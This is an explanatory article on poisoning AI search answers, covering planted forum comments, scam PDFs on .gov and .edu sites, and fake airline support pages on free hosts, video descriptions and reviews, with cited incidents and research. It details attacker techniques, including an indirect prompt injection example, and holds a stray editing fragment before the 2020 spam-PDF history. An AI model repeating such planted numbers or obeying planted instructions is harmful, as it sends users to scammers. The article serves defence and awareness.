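# How attackers plant content on public platforms and file hosts for AI systems to retrieve

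## How AI systems come to read pages that anyone can write

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, learns from text that its developer gathered before a cut-off date. For newer or more obscure topics, chatbots search the web and write their answers from the results. Google uses the same method to write AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its ordinary search results. Deep-research agents run many searches on one question and write a report with citations.

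Some of what AI systems read comes from sites where members of the public can add text, video or files. This material is usually called user-generated content (UGC), and it includes Reddit threads, Wikipedia articles, product reviews, YouTube video descriptions and pages on free web hosts. It is useful to AI systems because some of it comes from people with first-hand experience, such as cancelling a particular contract or owning a particular vacuum cleaner. But scammers, marketers and hoaxers can also use these sites to plant text for an AI system to find and repeat. Security researchers call this planted text a payload.

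### From the question to the answer

When someone asks a chatbot how to cancel a contract with Norvane, an invented internet provider, the chatbot usually rewrites the question before searching. According to OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT typically turns a question into one or more targeted queries for the companies that supply its search results. In the page's example, a researcher's question about new cancer drugs that target a protein called CCR8 becomes "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025", and after reading the first results ChatGPT may send a narrower query about one drug and one conference. Google uses what it calls query fan-out, in which the model generates a set of related searches at the same time. A question about a lawn full of weeds might produce separate searches for herbicides, chemical-free removal and prevention. Outsiders can guess the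 subject of these queries but can't know the exact wording in advance.

Each query goes to a search index, a store of pages that a search engine has collected with a crawler, a program that fetches web pages automatically. The index returns a list of addresses, each with a search snippet, an extract of about 25 words. Sometimes the model reads nothing more of the page. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) examined three open-source research agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*. By default, all three receive only the snippet of a Reddit thread, because they request pages in a simple way that Reddit blocks. A planted comment of 13 words can therefore make up about half of what the model reads from that result. Full threads in their material typically ran to between 2,000 and 19,000 characters, so the same comment would be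 a much smaller share of the text.

Other systems can open the pages they find. OpenAI says the search tool it offers to developers can run a search, open a page, and look for something within a page. A model can repeat these actions several times before it answers. Search Engine Land, a trade publication, reported that two models that are now older, GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4, usually ran two or three rounds of search per response and five to more than ten, respectively.

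In the retrieval step, the system adds outside text to what the model reads before answering. There is often too much text, so the system keeps only part of it. In the Cornell Tech tests, STORM gathered about 28 different pages per question. It joins their text and keeps the first 4,000 words. Co-STORM keeps the first 1,000 words per turn of its internal discussion. OmniThink splits pages into pieces of roughly 1,000 characters and keeps the three that best match each section of the report. A short comment near the top of a long thread therefore has a better chance of reaching the model than one at the bottom, which may be cut.

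Last, the model writes its answer and attaches citations. These are an incomplete record of what it read. OpenAI tells developers that its tool often consults more pages than it cites. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) draws on earlier studies to treat retrieval, citation and use in the answer as distinct stages. A system may visit a page without citing it, or cite a page and take very little from it.

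### Search index, live visit, training data

AI companies send crawlers to the same page for different purposes, and the purpose determines how quickly a planted sentence takes effect and how long it lasts. OpenAI uses OAI-SearchBot to build its search results, ChatGPT-User to visit pages when a user's question calls for it, and GPTBot to collect text that may go into training. Anthropic divides the work in the same way among Claude-SearchBot, Claude-User and ClaudeBot. Site owners can use a robots.txt file to admit one crawler and refuse another, but OpenAI says these rules may not apply to ChatGPT-User because a user initiates each visit. It also says that if a site admits both its search and training crawlers, it may use a single crawl for both purposes.

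Search indexes lag behind the live web by varying amounts of time. Google says crawling can take from a few days to a few weeks. Search Engine Land's *It can take hours to weeks for new content to be indexed* reports that John Mueller of Google gave a range of several hours to several weeks, and adds that news sites can be indexed within minutes. Liu and colleagues at Fudan University measured the time between publishing a post and an AI system citing it. Where systems cited their posts, this took from 24 hours to more than five days, and in a separate trial one system cited a new post within an hour. Deletions are also delayed, so if a moderator removes a comment, the index can keep the old text until the crawler returns.

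When an AI system visits a page live, it reads the page as it stands at that moment, so it sees a comment posted a minute ago but not one that has been deleted. The system needs the page's address first, though, and usually gets it from a search result, so it seldom reaches pages that aren't in a search index.

Training is the slowest way for an AI system to take in a page, and the hardest to undo. Months can pass between the crawl that copies a page and the release of a model trained on it. Deleting the original comment by then doesn't affect the model, because it has already learned from the copy.

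### Whose words the model is reading

A person looking at a web page can tell the article from the comments by the layout, usernames, dates and reply buttons. A model often gets far fewer of these cues, because software first strips out the HTML, the code that arranges the page, and keeps the words. In a simulation, *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) replaced real comments with short question-and-answer pairs, averaging about 37 words each, and ran the pages through an extraction program that two open training-data projects had used. The program discards menus and other boilerplate, but it kept about 72% of the planted comments as content. The test concerned training data, and the extraction software in a search tool may keep more or less.

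Even if the username survives the conversion to plain text, the person who wrote the comment chose it. Someone can name an account "Norvane Support Team", or begin a comment with a line that looks like a heading from the site's editors, and in plain text the forged heading looks the same as a real one. The page's address is harder to fake, but it identifies only the site, not who wrote a particular sentence on it. A model can often infer the author correctly from tone and context, but it has no reliable way to check that inference.

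Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, distinguish between the origin that a message claims and an origin that someone has authenticated. Across twelve models, they found that cues about the source changed how much a supplied answer influenced the model, independently of how likely the model had rated that answer beforehand. Even a label that anyone can write can evidently influence a model. They also found that, on one class of logic problem, models that correctly judged an answer wrong in one trial adopted it in another 93 to 100% of the time. Logic and science problems are very different from forum threads, so these results give reason to suspect similar problems in web search but don't measure them.

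Combining search results into a single answer makes matters worse. Ordinary search gives users a ranked list and leaves them to compare the sources, as Liu and colleagues point out. Someone looking for Norvane's cancellation number might notice that the company's site gives one number and a forum post another. An AI search tool picks one before the user sees either, and presents it as fluently as the rest of its answer. Users can check the citations, and OpenAI advises them to do so when accuracy matters, but many don't. BGR's *You Can Easily Trick AI Chatbots Like ChatGPT And Gemini*, a consumer-technology article, relays a Pew Research Center finding that people were about half as likely to click a link in Google's AI summary as one in a normal search. The ranked list wasn't safe either, since many people clicked the top result and looked no further, but it did show them the alternatives.

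### Glue on pizza

The best-known failure of this kind involved no attacker. In May 2024, shortly after Google announced AI Overviews for everyone in the United States, one of them recommended adding glue to pizza sauce. The advice came from a joke someone had posted on Reddit 11 years earlier.

Google's post *AI Overviews*, published soon afterwards, said that the feature only shows information that top web results support. According to the post, the feature seldom invents things, and its errors usually come from misreading the question, misreading the page or having too little good material. The glue answer fits that description well, because the system found a real page on the right subject and repeated what a person had written there without recognising it as a joke. Google blamed "sarcastic or troll-y content" from forums, which it otherwise described as a good source of first-hand information.

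Google then made more than a dozen changes. It limited satire, showed fewer AI Overviews on nonsensical questions, and restricted user-generated content in answers that could give misleading advice. In mid-June, Fortune (2024) reported that the glue answer still appeared sometimes. It also cited an estimate from BrightEdge, a marketing company, that the share of search results with AI Overviews had fallen from 84% to 15%. Google disputed the figure, saying that BrightEdge had looked at a narrow and unrepresentative set of searches. The product has changed a great deal since then, but the case remains useful because it shows how a stray comment on a public platform can end up in an AI answer without anyone trying to put it there.

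### What attackers plant

Payloads come in three kinds, and the Norvane question can illustrate each of them.

An attacker plants a false fact so that an AI system will repeat it. For example, in a forum thread about leaving Norvane, a stranger writes that the company has changed its cancellation phone number and gives a scammer's number as the new one.

A promotion pushes a product, a service or an idea. In the same thread, an account posing as a relieved former customer praises Velorn, a firm invented for this example that cancels people's contracts for a fee. The post is deceptive because the customer is fake, whether or not Velorn provides a real service.

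A third comment tells any AI system reading the thread to send people who ask about Norvane to a particular website and to leave the company's own site out of the answer. This is called indirect prompt injection, which means placing an instruction in outside content so that an AI system reading the content will follow the instruction.

For an attack to succeed, the model must accept a planted false fact or promotion, or follow a planted instruction. The difference matters for defence because software can look for commands aimed at machines, but a false phone number given in a helpful tone resembles many honest posts. Liu and colleagues used no instructions in their experiments and wrote posts that would read as ordinary evidence.

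### Search poisoning, GEO and data voids

Search poisoning means manipulating search results so that fraudulent or malicious pages rank high. It is older than AI search and originally targeted people who would click the links. AI systems use the same kinds of index, and sometimes the same index, so a poisoned result can now reach people who never see the search results. Google has accordingly widened its definition of spam to include attempts to manipulate the AI-written answers in Google Search.

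Generative engine optimization (GEO) means writing or placing content so that AI systems are more likely to retrieve, cite or repeat it. The name echoes search engine optimization (SEO), the business of getting pages to rank well in search results, which Zhang and colleagues describe as an industry of more than $80 billion a year. They also cite the research that first framed GEO as an optimization problem, which found that authoritative wording, quotations, citations and statistics affected whether a source appeared in an answer. Much GEO is harmless, such as a manufacturer stating a battery's life plainly on its own website, but the term also covers a firm buying fifty fake testimonials. Google tells site owners that many of the GEO tricks being sold do not work and that seeking "inauthentic mentions" across the web helps less than it might seem. That advice covers only Google's products,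 and Google has an interest in discouraging the practice.

GEO is easiest in data voids, questions on which the web holds so little that one new page can supply the answer. Google used the term in 2024 to explain another strange AI Overview, about how many rocks a person should eat. Practically nobody had ever asked Google that question, and almost the only page that dealt with it was satire republished on a geological software company's site. Voids are less rare than that example suggests. BGR reports that, by Google's count, roughly 15% of searches in 2025 had never been made before. Thomas Germain, a BBC reporter, exploited a void when he got AI systems to present him as the champion hot-dog eater among journalists, since presumably no other page named one. An attacker can also create a void by coining a name for a product or concept that appears nowhere else.

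### What an attacker needs

A planted sentence appears in an AI system's answer only if the attacker can write to a page, the page is indexed, and the system retrieves the page and uses the sentence.

*Write access* means being able to put text on a page that an AI system might read. On an open platform, an attacker needs only an account that can post comments. Owning a website also gives write access, but a new site starts out unknown, while an existing thread may already rank well. Zhang and colleagues note that research on poisoned document collections has tended to assume that attackers have write access, which is unrealistic for a company's private files but quite realistic for Reddit.

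For planted text to be indexed, a crawler must collect it before a moderator removes it. To appear in Google's AI features, a page must be in the index and eligible to show a snippet. The attacker has limited control over the timing because Google lets people request a new crawl only for pages they manage, so someone who comments on another site's page has to wait for the next crawl. Search engines can find a new page on a blogging service sooner, since most such services submit new content to them automatically.

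Many attempts probably fail at *retrieval*, because a page can be indexed and never rank. The attacker needs exposure, meaning that a search returns the planted text to the AI system. An attacker who doesn't know what people will ask can still improve the odds by running searches on a subject, noting which pages that anyone can write to keep coming up, and adding text to those. There is some evidence that the search step matters more than the model's preferences among the results. *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* (2026), a study of political questions, found that systems citing few primary sources had also received fewer of them from the search, along with more pages that outsiders can easily write to. The paper attributes the difference to how the systems search, for instance the queries they write, rather than to which results the models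 prefer.

*Use in the answer* means that the text survives whatever cutting the system does and that the model then repeats it, or obeys it if it is an instruction. Citation alone is not enough, since a report can cite the thread and never name Velorn. Researchers therefore track the mention rate, the share of answers that name the thing the planted text promotes. In the Cornell Tech experiments no report named the planted product without exposure, which gives a simple product:

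chance of a mention = chance of exposure × chance of a mention once exposed

If searches return the text in half of all runs, and half of those runs end in a mention, then a quarter of all answers contain the promotion.

Different organizations control these conditions. A forum's moderators can take away write access, a search company decides what to index and how to rank it, and an AI company decides what its model does with the text. When a moderator deletes the comment with the false Norvane number, the forum usually can't tell whether an AI system has already read it.

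## Scam documents on government and university websites

An outsider who manages to put a PDF on a university's website controls the whole document, whereas a forum comment is only a small part of someone else's page. The PDF also has an address ending in .edu. Spammers have used files like these for years to reach people through ordinary search. Since 2025, security companies and journalists have reported that false phone numbers from such files also appear in AI-written answers.

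### Upload forms, shared drives and hacked sites

Many public bodies let visitors send them documents through online forms, such as a letter attached to a complaint about factory fumes. The website's software saves the file on a server and gives it a web address. If the settings let anyone with the address open the file, a crawler can open it too, and the file can enter a search index before any staff member has read it. An outsider can therefore publish a document this way without stealing a password.

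Files promoting pornography, financial scams and "undressing" software appeared on dozens of US government sites in late 2025. The Mojave Desert Air Quality Management District found that someone had uploaded files through its online complaint portal, according to KCUR's *Kansas attorney general site hosts illicit content in apparent national scam campaign* (2025). Granicus, which supplies web services to the district and more than 7,000 other public bodies, said there had been no security breach. It said that someone had "abused" certain public-facing services and that Google had indexed the files automatically.

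Gizmodo's *U.S. Government Websites Are Hosting PDFs Promoting Porn and Scams* collects similar explanations from other agencies, drawing on 404 Media and a local newspaper. Washington State's Department of Veterans Affairs suspected a group calendar that accepted uploads, and California's Secretary of State pointed to a portal for submitting documents. Indiana blamed a surge of bots on three applications run by its health department. Some affected sites didn't use Granicus, so a fault in that company's product can't explain every case.

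Universities are also vulnerable because they let many people publish. A Stanford spokesperson told *The Stanford Daily* that the university allows members of its community to host content that search engines can reach. The newspaper's *Stanford subdomains targeted by black-hat SEO attacks* (2026) also quotes Kimberly Ruth, a doctoral student in computer security, who said that a research lab setting up a site doesn't want "a ton of hoops" to jump through. On a shared drive, anyone who controls an account, even if it isn't theirs, may be able to publish a file under the university's name.

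The third route is to break into a website. Attackers often target WordPress, a widely used program for running websites, partly because many sites add plug-ins and then neglect to update them. Search Engine Roundtable's *FBI Says SEO Poisoning Led To $28 Million In Ransomware Payments* (2026) reports that the FBI has counted more than 1,000 infected WordPress sites in a single operation, Gootloader, which uses search poisoning to bring people to malware. The FBI's notice doesn't concern AI answers, but it shows how many hacked sites one group can use.

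Press reports often call a site "hacked" without establishing which of these things happened. SC Media's *AI-generated porn pushed via hijacked State.gov sites* counts at least 38 affected .gov sites in the 2025 wave, but also cites security researcher Dominic Alvieri, who said attackers had not exploited the sites. At Stanford, three specialists offered three possible causes: a compromised code library, a badly configured server and a hijacked web application. Whoever fixes the site needs to know the cause, because changing passwords does not secure a form that publishes whatever it receives.

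### Spam PDFs before AI search

` text's absence of one, so none needs fixing.
- The reference to the AI cases below stays because it links this history to the rest of the section.
</guideline_check>

<rewritten>
The method predates the chatbots: around 2020, spammers placed articles on government and university sites about hacking social media accounts, and the articles led readers to malware and scams. HSToday's *Hacked Government, College Sites Push Malware Via Fake Hacking Tools* lists the US National Institutes of Health, Rutgers University and the University of Michigan among the victims. Both universities also appear in the AI cases below. Georgia Tech told SecurityWeek that the weakness came from how each site had configured its forms, which made it hard for commercial security scanners to find. UNESCO, the United Nations cultural agency, confirmed that the attacker had uploaded files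 to its site through a web form.

A larger wave came to light in June 2023, when John Scott-Railton of Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found PDFs advertising services for breaking into Instagram, Facebook and Snapchat accounts. TechRadar's *Criminals publish ads for hacking services on US government websites* reports that they appeared on the .gov sites of at least six states and on sites at Berkeley, Stanford and Yale. Scott-Railton suspected misconfigured services, among other weaknesses. SC Media quotes him as saying that the files contained only text pointing to a scam service, but that the same people could have uploaded malicious files. Discus' *Scammers Advertise Hacking Services On US Government Websites* (2023), a notice from a small IT company, adds that people suspected an outdated component of Kentico, another program for running websites, and that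 the US cybersecurity agency CISA was working with the affected sites. Later that summer, TechSpot relayed a WIRED report about offers of free Fortnite and Roblox rewards hidden on dozens of .gov and .org domains.

The best long-run count of affected sites comes from requests to remove pirated content from Google's results. Performers on OnlyFans, a subscription site known for adult content, hire companies to find pirated copies of their work and file these requests. When a request names a page on a university or government site, someone has probably tampered with the site. *Adult Supervision*, by the security company UpGuard, used these requests to identify 1,799 .edu, .gov and equivalent domains in 77 countries between September 2011 and May 2026. The yearly number rose from 80 in 2020 to 394 in 2023 and 675 in 2025.

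Some of that rise reflects better detection, as UpGuard acknowledges, because far more performers now pay companies to look for pirated copies of their work. The method also misses files without pirated content, such as those listing made-up customer service numbers, because performers have no copyright claim over them. The figures show that outsiders keep finding ways to put files on trusted sites, but they don't measure how many of those sites hold scam numbers.

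### ZeroFox and the University of Michigan files

In July 2025 ZeroFox, a company that sells protection against online impersonation, published *SEO Poisoning Is Abusing LLMs*, a short report on scam files that had reached an AI answer. The report begins with a Bing search for a way to contact a travel company. One of the first results was a PDF with false contact details on a University of Michigan share drive. The analysts then found dozens of such PDFs from the previous 24 hours, with false details for companies in several industries.

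The scammers phrased their titles as customers' questions. Bullock's *SEO Poisoning*, a ZeroFox marketing post, gives the pattern as "How do I speak to someone at [Brand]?" For Norvane, the invented internet provider from the previous section, the file would be titled "How do I speak to someone at Norvane?" and would list the scammer's number as the answer. The title closely resembles what a customer might type, and probably also the query a chatbot would write for them.

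ZeroFox found false numbers on other official domains, including sites at the University of Texas, Texas A&M, Washington University in St. Louis, the University of Maryland and the Pennsylvania Gaming Control Board. The scammers then reposted the material on Goodreads, a book site where members can also post quotations, and shared long lists of links on Pastebin, a site for publishing plain text. ZeroFox thought the reposting was probably meant to help search engines find the files. That is plausible, because crawlers discover many pages by following links, and a file uploaded through a form may have no link pointing to it.

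The analysts also found one of the numbers presented as a genuine contact number in an AI-written result on Google. The same number appeared in a PDF on a University of Texas site, and ZeroFox connects the AI result to the campaign through this match. The analysts found the Michigan files separately, in Bing. ZeroFox says it reproduced the effect with other numbers and brands, but doesn't report how many searches it ran or how many returned the correct number. It rated the report's criticality as low.

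Bullock describes the scammers as "training" language models. The files were almost certainly too new for that, so retrieval is the much better explanation.

### The Graphika case

Graphika, which sells monitoring of online manipulation, describes a similar campaign in an undated post. It found PDFs on subdomains of 14 websites, including local government and university sites. Attackers had probably compromised the websites, many of which were built on WordPress. The files repeated scam phone numbers alongside common search phrases, such as a question about adding money to Apple Pay without a debit card. Several unrelated sites displayed the same browser icon, which suggested to Graphika that one operation was behind them.

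The scammers wanted calls from users of Apple Pay, Venmo and Cash App, including people trying to report fraud. Someone reporting fraud has a reason to hurry and expects questions about their account. In one search, Google's AI Overview combined material from the PDFs with legitimate advice and listed a scam number as a key contact. The genuine advice probably made the number more convincing.

Graphika has tracked that number in nearly identical scams since at least November 2016, more than seven years before Google released AI Overviews to the American public. Scammers usually discard numbers much faster. Cisco Talos' *Insights into the clustering and reuse of phone numbers in scam emails* reports a median lifespan of 14 days for the numbers in its data, and explains that scammers rotate them to evade filters that block numbers with a bad reputation. Such filters may not cover a PDF on a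 neglected website, which could be why this number lasted. Its age also suggests that the scammers built their campaign for ordinary search and reached a new audience through the AI Overview without changing much.

### What reporters found in 2026

Both ZeroFox and Graphika sell services to counter the problem they describe. Michelle Couch-Friedman, ombudsman of the travel website The Points Guy, has since found the same pattern through her own searches. For *The surprising new way scammers are fooling Google and cheating travelers* (2026), she asked Google dozens of questions about refunds and booking changes. PDFs on Rutgers University's website kept appearing in the ordinary results, in AI Overviews and in AI Mode, Google's conversational search. She could reach the files only through the links in Google, not by browsing the university's site. Rutgers was sceptical until she sent the addresses.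 Its IT staff then found and deleted the files. She estimates that hundreds of articles were planted.

For searches about Swiss International Air Lines, AI Mode gave scam phone numbers from a hacked page at the University of California, Merced, and from the hacked website of a fertility clinic. A question about changing a Royal Caribbean cruise returned the real number alongside a false one, which came from a PDF full of search keywords on the website of the federal office that coordinates health information technology. Couch-Friedman thought anyone who opened the PDF would recognise it as spam, but customers can dial the number from the AI answer without opening the file.

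She began investigating after a reader, Marcia Hannon, searched Google for Swiss in July 2026 and called a number it displayed. The man who answered sent her an authorisation form, and American Express soon flagged a $4,500 charge on her card as suspicious. Hannon couldn't remember which website the number came from, so it is unclear whether a planted file was responsible. The investigation confirms that such files reach Google's AI answers, but it can't establish how often because a reporter chose the searches.

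Three Israeli security researchers give larger numbers in Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability*, from September 2026. They say their detection system has found active attacks on 374 brands and that thousands of new posts appear every day on government sites, academic sites and social networks. The newspaper doesn't describe any outside check of these counts.

At Stanford, the attackers used redirects instead of documents. Pages belonging to a computer science course and the campus public safety department redirected visitors to a site selling weight-loss pills. According to The Stanford Daily, a Gemini summary about losing weight quickly listed the hijacked pages, which had real Stanford addresses, as official Stanford websites.

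### Why PDFs, and why so many copies

PDFs suit the purpose partly because public bodies handle them all day, so upload forms usually accept them. A PDF also works on its own, and adding one to a folder of thousands changes nothing that visitors or staff normally see. To change a university's home page, by contrast, an attacker must get into the software that runs the site, and visitors may notice the result. Bullock describes PDFs as easy to index and hard to monitor.

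The attacker also controls the whole document, so a scam number is more likely to survive when a system extracts only part of the text than it would be in a comment in a long thread. A scam PDF can use the user's question as its title and repeat the answer in every paragraph, so almost any extract will contain the number. Attackers can also add phrases that genuine pages don't use. AI Mode's responses to Couch-Friedman included advice to ask for a "tier-two" agent and listed one scam number as the airline's "Primary US escalation line". If the airline publishes nothing under such a name, a search for an escalation line has no official page to match, and the scammer's file can fill this data void.

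Copies help in two different ways. The first is simply that more files mean more chances of exposure. Suppose that each copy has a 2% chance of appearing among the results that an AI system receives. If the chances were independent, 50 copies would give the scammer about a 64% chance that at least one appeared:

1 − (1 − 0.02)^50 ≈ 0.64

The real gain is probably smaller, because a search engine that recognises one copy as spam may well catch the others.

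Scam documents can also create false confirmation. People reasonably trust a number more when several sources agree on it, but agreement is evidence only if the sources are independent. If two websites each give a wrong number one time in ten and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong only one time in a hundred. If the same person wrote both pages, the chance of error stays at one in ten. A university PDF, a Goodreads post and a government PDF that all come from one scammer likewise amount to a single source.

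A reader might notice identical wording or wonder why a book site lists an airline's phone number. An AI system has the text it needs to notice this too, but the user sees only the finished answer, perhaps with citations that make it look reliable. Frank on Fraud's *AI Search Poisoning*, a blog post about research by the security company Aurascape, says that scammers spread fake numbers across hacked websites, YouTube videos and Yelp reviews, so one scammer's number can seem to have several unrelated sources. ZeroFox says that the number and variety of copies lead models to treat the scam numbers as legitimate. That may be true, but its report doesn't separate this effect from the simpler fact that fifty copies are more likely than one to turn up in a search.

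### Search ranking or the model's own preference

ZeroFox says that models such as Gemini and Copilot score sources by domain and generally rate .gov and .edu as more trustworthy. Its report gives no evidence of this scoring and doesn't explain how ZeroFox learned of it.

A domain's reputation could affect an AI answer at two points. The search engine may rank a PDF highly because it is on a university's website, and the model then simply uses the file it receives. Or the model may receive several results and give more weight to the one with an .edu address. Either would produce the kind of answer ZeroFox found.

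Search ranking probably explains much of why AI systems retrieve these files. ZeroFox first found the Michigan PDF in ordinary Bing results, and the Rutgers files ranked highly in both Google's ordinary results and its AI answers. Spammers were also planting files on these domains long before AI systems wrote answers from web pages. UpGuard calls the practice parasite SEO, which means using a site that already ranks well to raise one's own material in search results. Emma Dauterman, a computer scientist at Stanford, gave the same explanation for the attack there, and Graphika also cites search ranking in its own case.

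Scammers don't need a government or university domain. AI Mode, for example, took a number from the fertility clinic's hacked pages. ABP Live's *Google’s AI Search Is Accidentally Helping Scammers* reports that experts suspect scammers of planting numbers across many little-known websites. In *Poisoning the Algorithm*, hrtywhy, an individual researcher in Indonesia, found false helplines on community sites that appeared in both Google's results and Gemini's answers. Even without an attacker, AI systems often take phone numbers from unofficial pages. The marketing agency Seer Interactive tested 178 prompts for *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time* and found that 59% of the cited sources were third-party sites.

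An .edu address might also influence a model directly. Kawada and Kellis, whose experiments the previous section described, found that a claimed source can change how much a supplied answer influences a model. A researcher could measure the effect of the address by giving a model the same search results in the same order, changing only the address attached to the false number, and comparing how often the number appeared in the answers. ZeroFox reports no such test. Ranking alone is enough to explain the cases that ZeroFox, Graphika and The Points Guy describe, though it is reasonable to guess that models also favor government and university addresses.

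Who can best fix the problem depends on whether search ranking alone is responsible or models also give more weight to .edu and .gov addresses. If ranking is responsible, search companies could give a site's reputation less weight when a page has nothing to do with the site's usual subject, such as a cruise line's customer service number on a health technology office's website. If models also give these addresses more weight, AI companies would need to change that too, because planted files that got past the search engine's filters would still have an advantage.

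### How institutions have responded

Most institutions acted after an outsider told them about the files. The Mojave Desert district took its website down and contacted Granicus, which then blocked public access to uploaded documents. Washington's Department of Veterans Affairs identified ten internet addresses behind the uploads and blocked them. The Kansas attorney general's office declined to say how the files appeared or what it would do about them. Brian Penny, the freelance journalist who alerted many of the agencies, compared the work to whack-a-mole because more sites turned up each time he got one cleaned.

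The Kansas links no longer worked by the Tuesday after reporters opened them, but KCUR could still see them on Google. Couch-Friedman found that AI Mode was still using the hacked Merced page after the university took it down, and says such traces can last for days or weeks. The Israeli researchers add that AI systems continue to draw on copies in public web archives after the original is gone.

Prevention takes less effort than cleanup. ZeroFox recommends that universities and agencies put a login or a bot check in front of their upload forms and watch for sudden increases in the number of files. A login would stop many automated uploads, but it might also deter a resident who wants to complain without creating an account. *FBI ties SEO poisoning on hacked WordPress sites to $28 million* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the FBI's Gootloader notice advises site owners to check Search Console, Google's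 free tool for seeing which searches lead to a site, for queries unrelated to their work. If a university's site starts appearing in searches for airline refunds, for example, it probably hosts files that the university doesn't know about.

Google told The Points Guy that it was continuing to strengthen its defences against spam, according to Travel Noire's *Scammers Are Manipulating Google’s AI Search Results To Target Travelers* (2026). When the Israeli researchers reported their findings as a security flaw, Google classed misleading AI-generated information as outside the scope of its vulnerability reward program, according to Globes. OpenAI closed their report as "not reproducible", saying that a model's answers vary from one query to the next. Most of the impersonated companies that the researchers contacted replied that the problem was not theirs to solve because nobody had breached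 their systems.

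## False support numbers on free web pages, video descriptions and review sites

Scammers can publish false support numbers on free web hosts, video sites and review sites as well as through university upload forms. These sites accept text from anyone who opens an account, and AI systems can find it there. In late 2025 two security companies, Cyjax and Aurascape, described campaigns against airline customers that used such sites. They explain in some detail how scammers build the pages, but offer less evidence on how often AI systems repeat the numbers or whether the scammers were targeting AI systems at all.

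### Fourteen airlines and one phone number

*Engine Fault* (Woodard, 2025) describes at least 154 fake support pages imitating 14 airlines, including KLM, Delta, Lufthansa and Wizz Air. Cyjax, which sells information about online threats, published the report in October 2025. The scammers put all the pages on pages.dev, a free hosting service run by the internet company Cloudflare, where users can choose the first part of their site's address. They chose names such as "official-klm-guide" and "official-wizz-air-help".

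The scammers made a separate site for each of the 14 airlines, all with the same layout. The front page was a directory that linked to ten help pages and gave the false number only once, at the bottom. That makes exactly 154 pages across the 14 sites, so the scammers probably filled in a template. Search engines often rank a page higher when other pages link to it, which Woodard thinks is why the scammers included the directories. The directories also give a crawler that finds the front page a path to the rest of the site.

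The help pages were plain text with no CSS, the code that sets a page's fonts, colours and layout, so they would have looked very little like an airline's website. Woodard suggests that the scammers wanted search crawlers to identify the content easily. Or they may have skipped the styling simply because plain pages are the quickest to produce in bulk.

The text repeated the airline's name alongside phrases such as "Contact List", "Support Guide" and "Customer Service". A page imitating Singapore Airlines gave the phone number nine times. A page about KLM contained a list of related searches, modelled on Google's "People also search for" feature, so that the page would match more of the ways a customer might ask for the number. The same phone number appeared on every site, which is the main reason for treating them as one campaign.

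The scammers also put search terms in the page addresses. One KLM page had an address made from the words "KLM Royal Dutch Airlines USA contact numbers complete 2025 support guide", joined by hyphens. ZeroFox had warned about similar pages.dev addresses in July, including some that began with "how do I contact" and a brand's name, so Cyjax had probably found one example of a wider practice.

Woodard also notes that the sites had no MX record, the entry that specifies where a domain's email is delivered, and infers that the scammers wanted phone calls instead of replies to phishing emails. The missing record is weak evidence, because customers of a free host generally can't create one for an address that the host owns. The nine copies of the phone number are stronger evidence that the scammers wanted calls.

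Victims of this scam call the scammer themselves, often after following the usual advice to look up a company's number instead of trusting an unexpected caller.

Free hosting keeps the scammer's costs low. If Cloudflare removes a site, the scammer can publish the same pages under another name or on another host. In its warning about fake airline hotlines, EVZ, the European Consumer Centre in Germany, lists an address on the hosting company DigitalOcean. ZeroFox found false numbers on Zoho Desk and Intercom, which businesses use to publish customer help pages. When The Points Guy's ombudsman searched for Expedia in 2026, Google's AI Mode displayed a single number for 24-hour support. According to Travel Noire, that number came from spam on Google's own domain.

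### Labelling a false answer for search engines

Cyjax also found an older scam, no longer active, aimed at customers of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. The scam's web page contained FAQPage markup, which is code that visitors don't see. Website owners use it to label questions and their answers for search engines. The scammers entered "How do I speak to a live agent at Coinbase?" as the question and put their own phone number in the answer.

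Google can use this markup to show questions in its search results, and clicking a question opens the answer underneath. A Coinbase customer could therefore read the false number on Google's page without visiting the scammer's site. The markup doesn't prove that an answer is correct or that the person who wrote it works for Coinbase.

Woodard shows the code but no Google result made from it, so it is unclear whether the trick worked. Scammers did get into a similar part of Google's results around the same time. Ovide (2024), in *Don’t trust Google for customer service numbers. It might be a scam*, describes apparent impostors of Coinbase and Delta in "People also ask", a panel of expandable questions near the top of the page. They were still there 24 hours after she told Google about them.

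FAQPage markup may have less direct influence on an AI system. Software that converts a page to plain text often discards this markup. The model would then see the question and answer only if they also appeared in the visible text. The markup could still help the attacker indirectly if it made the page more prominent in the search results the AI system receives.

### Video descriptions and Yelp reviews

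In December 2025 Aurascape, which sells security software to companies that use AI, reported that scammers were planting false airline support numbers online. They used hacked government and university websites, like those in the previous section, as well as YouTube and Yelp, where they only needed accounts.

On YouTube, scammers posted low-quality videos from channels with names such as "Travelsupport-q4n", according to Frank on Fraud. They filled the video descriptions with airline names, phrases such as "customer care" and their phone numbers. On Yelp they put the numbers in fake reviews, where a phone number doesn't look out of place because customers often share practical tips. A scammer could review a shop run by Norvane, the invented internet provider, complain about the queue and add that a call to the support line had solved everything.

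Gizmodo, citing Aurascape's technical report, mainly describes the scammers' PDFs and web pages. These copied the likely wording of users' questions, answered them in short question-and-answer or list form, and repeated the airline's name and the false phone number several times. Aurascape says this format is easy for language models to parse and quote. It also keeps the airline's name and the number close together, so even a short extract is likely to contain both.

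Some scammers also disguise the numbers. The Israeli researchers whose work Globes reported in September 2026 found phone numbers containing emojis and unusual characters from Unicode, the international standard for computer text. A filter that searches for a known scam number in ordinary digits can miss these versions, but a language model may still recognize the number and print it normally.

To test whether AI systems would repeat the planted numbers, Aurascape's researchers asked Perplexity, an AI search service, for the official Emirates reservations number. Perplexity gave them a scam number and called it the airline's official hotline. When they asked separately about booking a British Airways flight, it gave the same number and described it as a "commonly used" reservations line. Two competing airlines are very unlikely to share a reservations number, but a customer who asks about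 only one of them would not see that the number is repeated.

Google's AI Overview gave several false support numbers for Emirates, along with step-by-step booking instructions. It cited ten sources, which would have made the answer look unusually well supported. Some appeared to be government and university websites, but Frank on Fraud reports that scammers had hacked or manipulated all ten.

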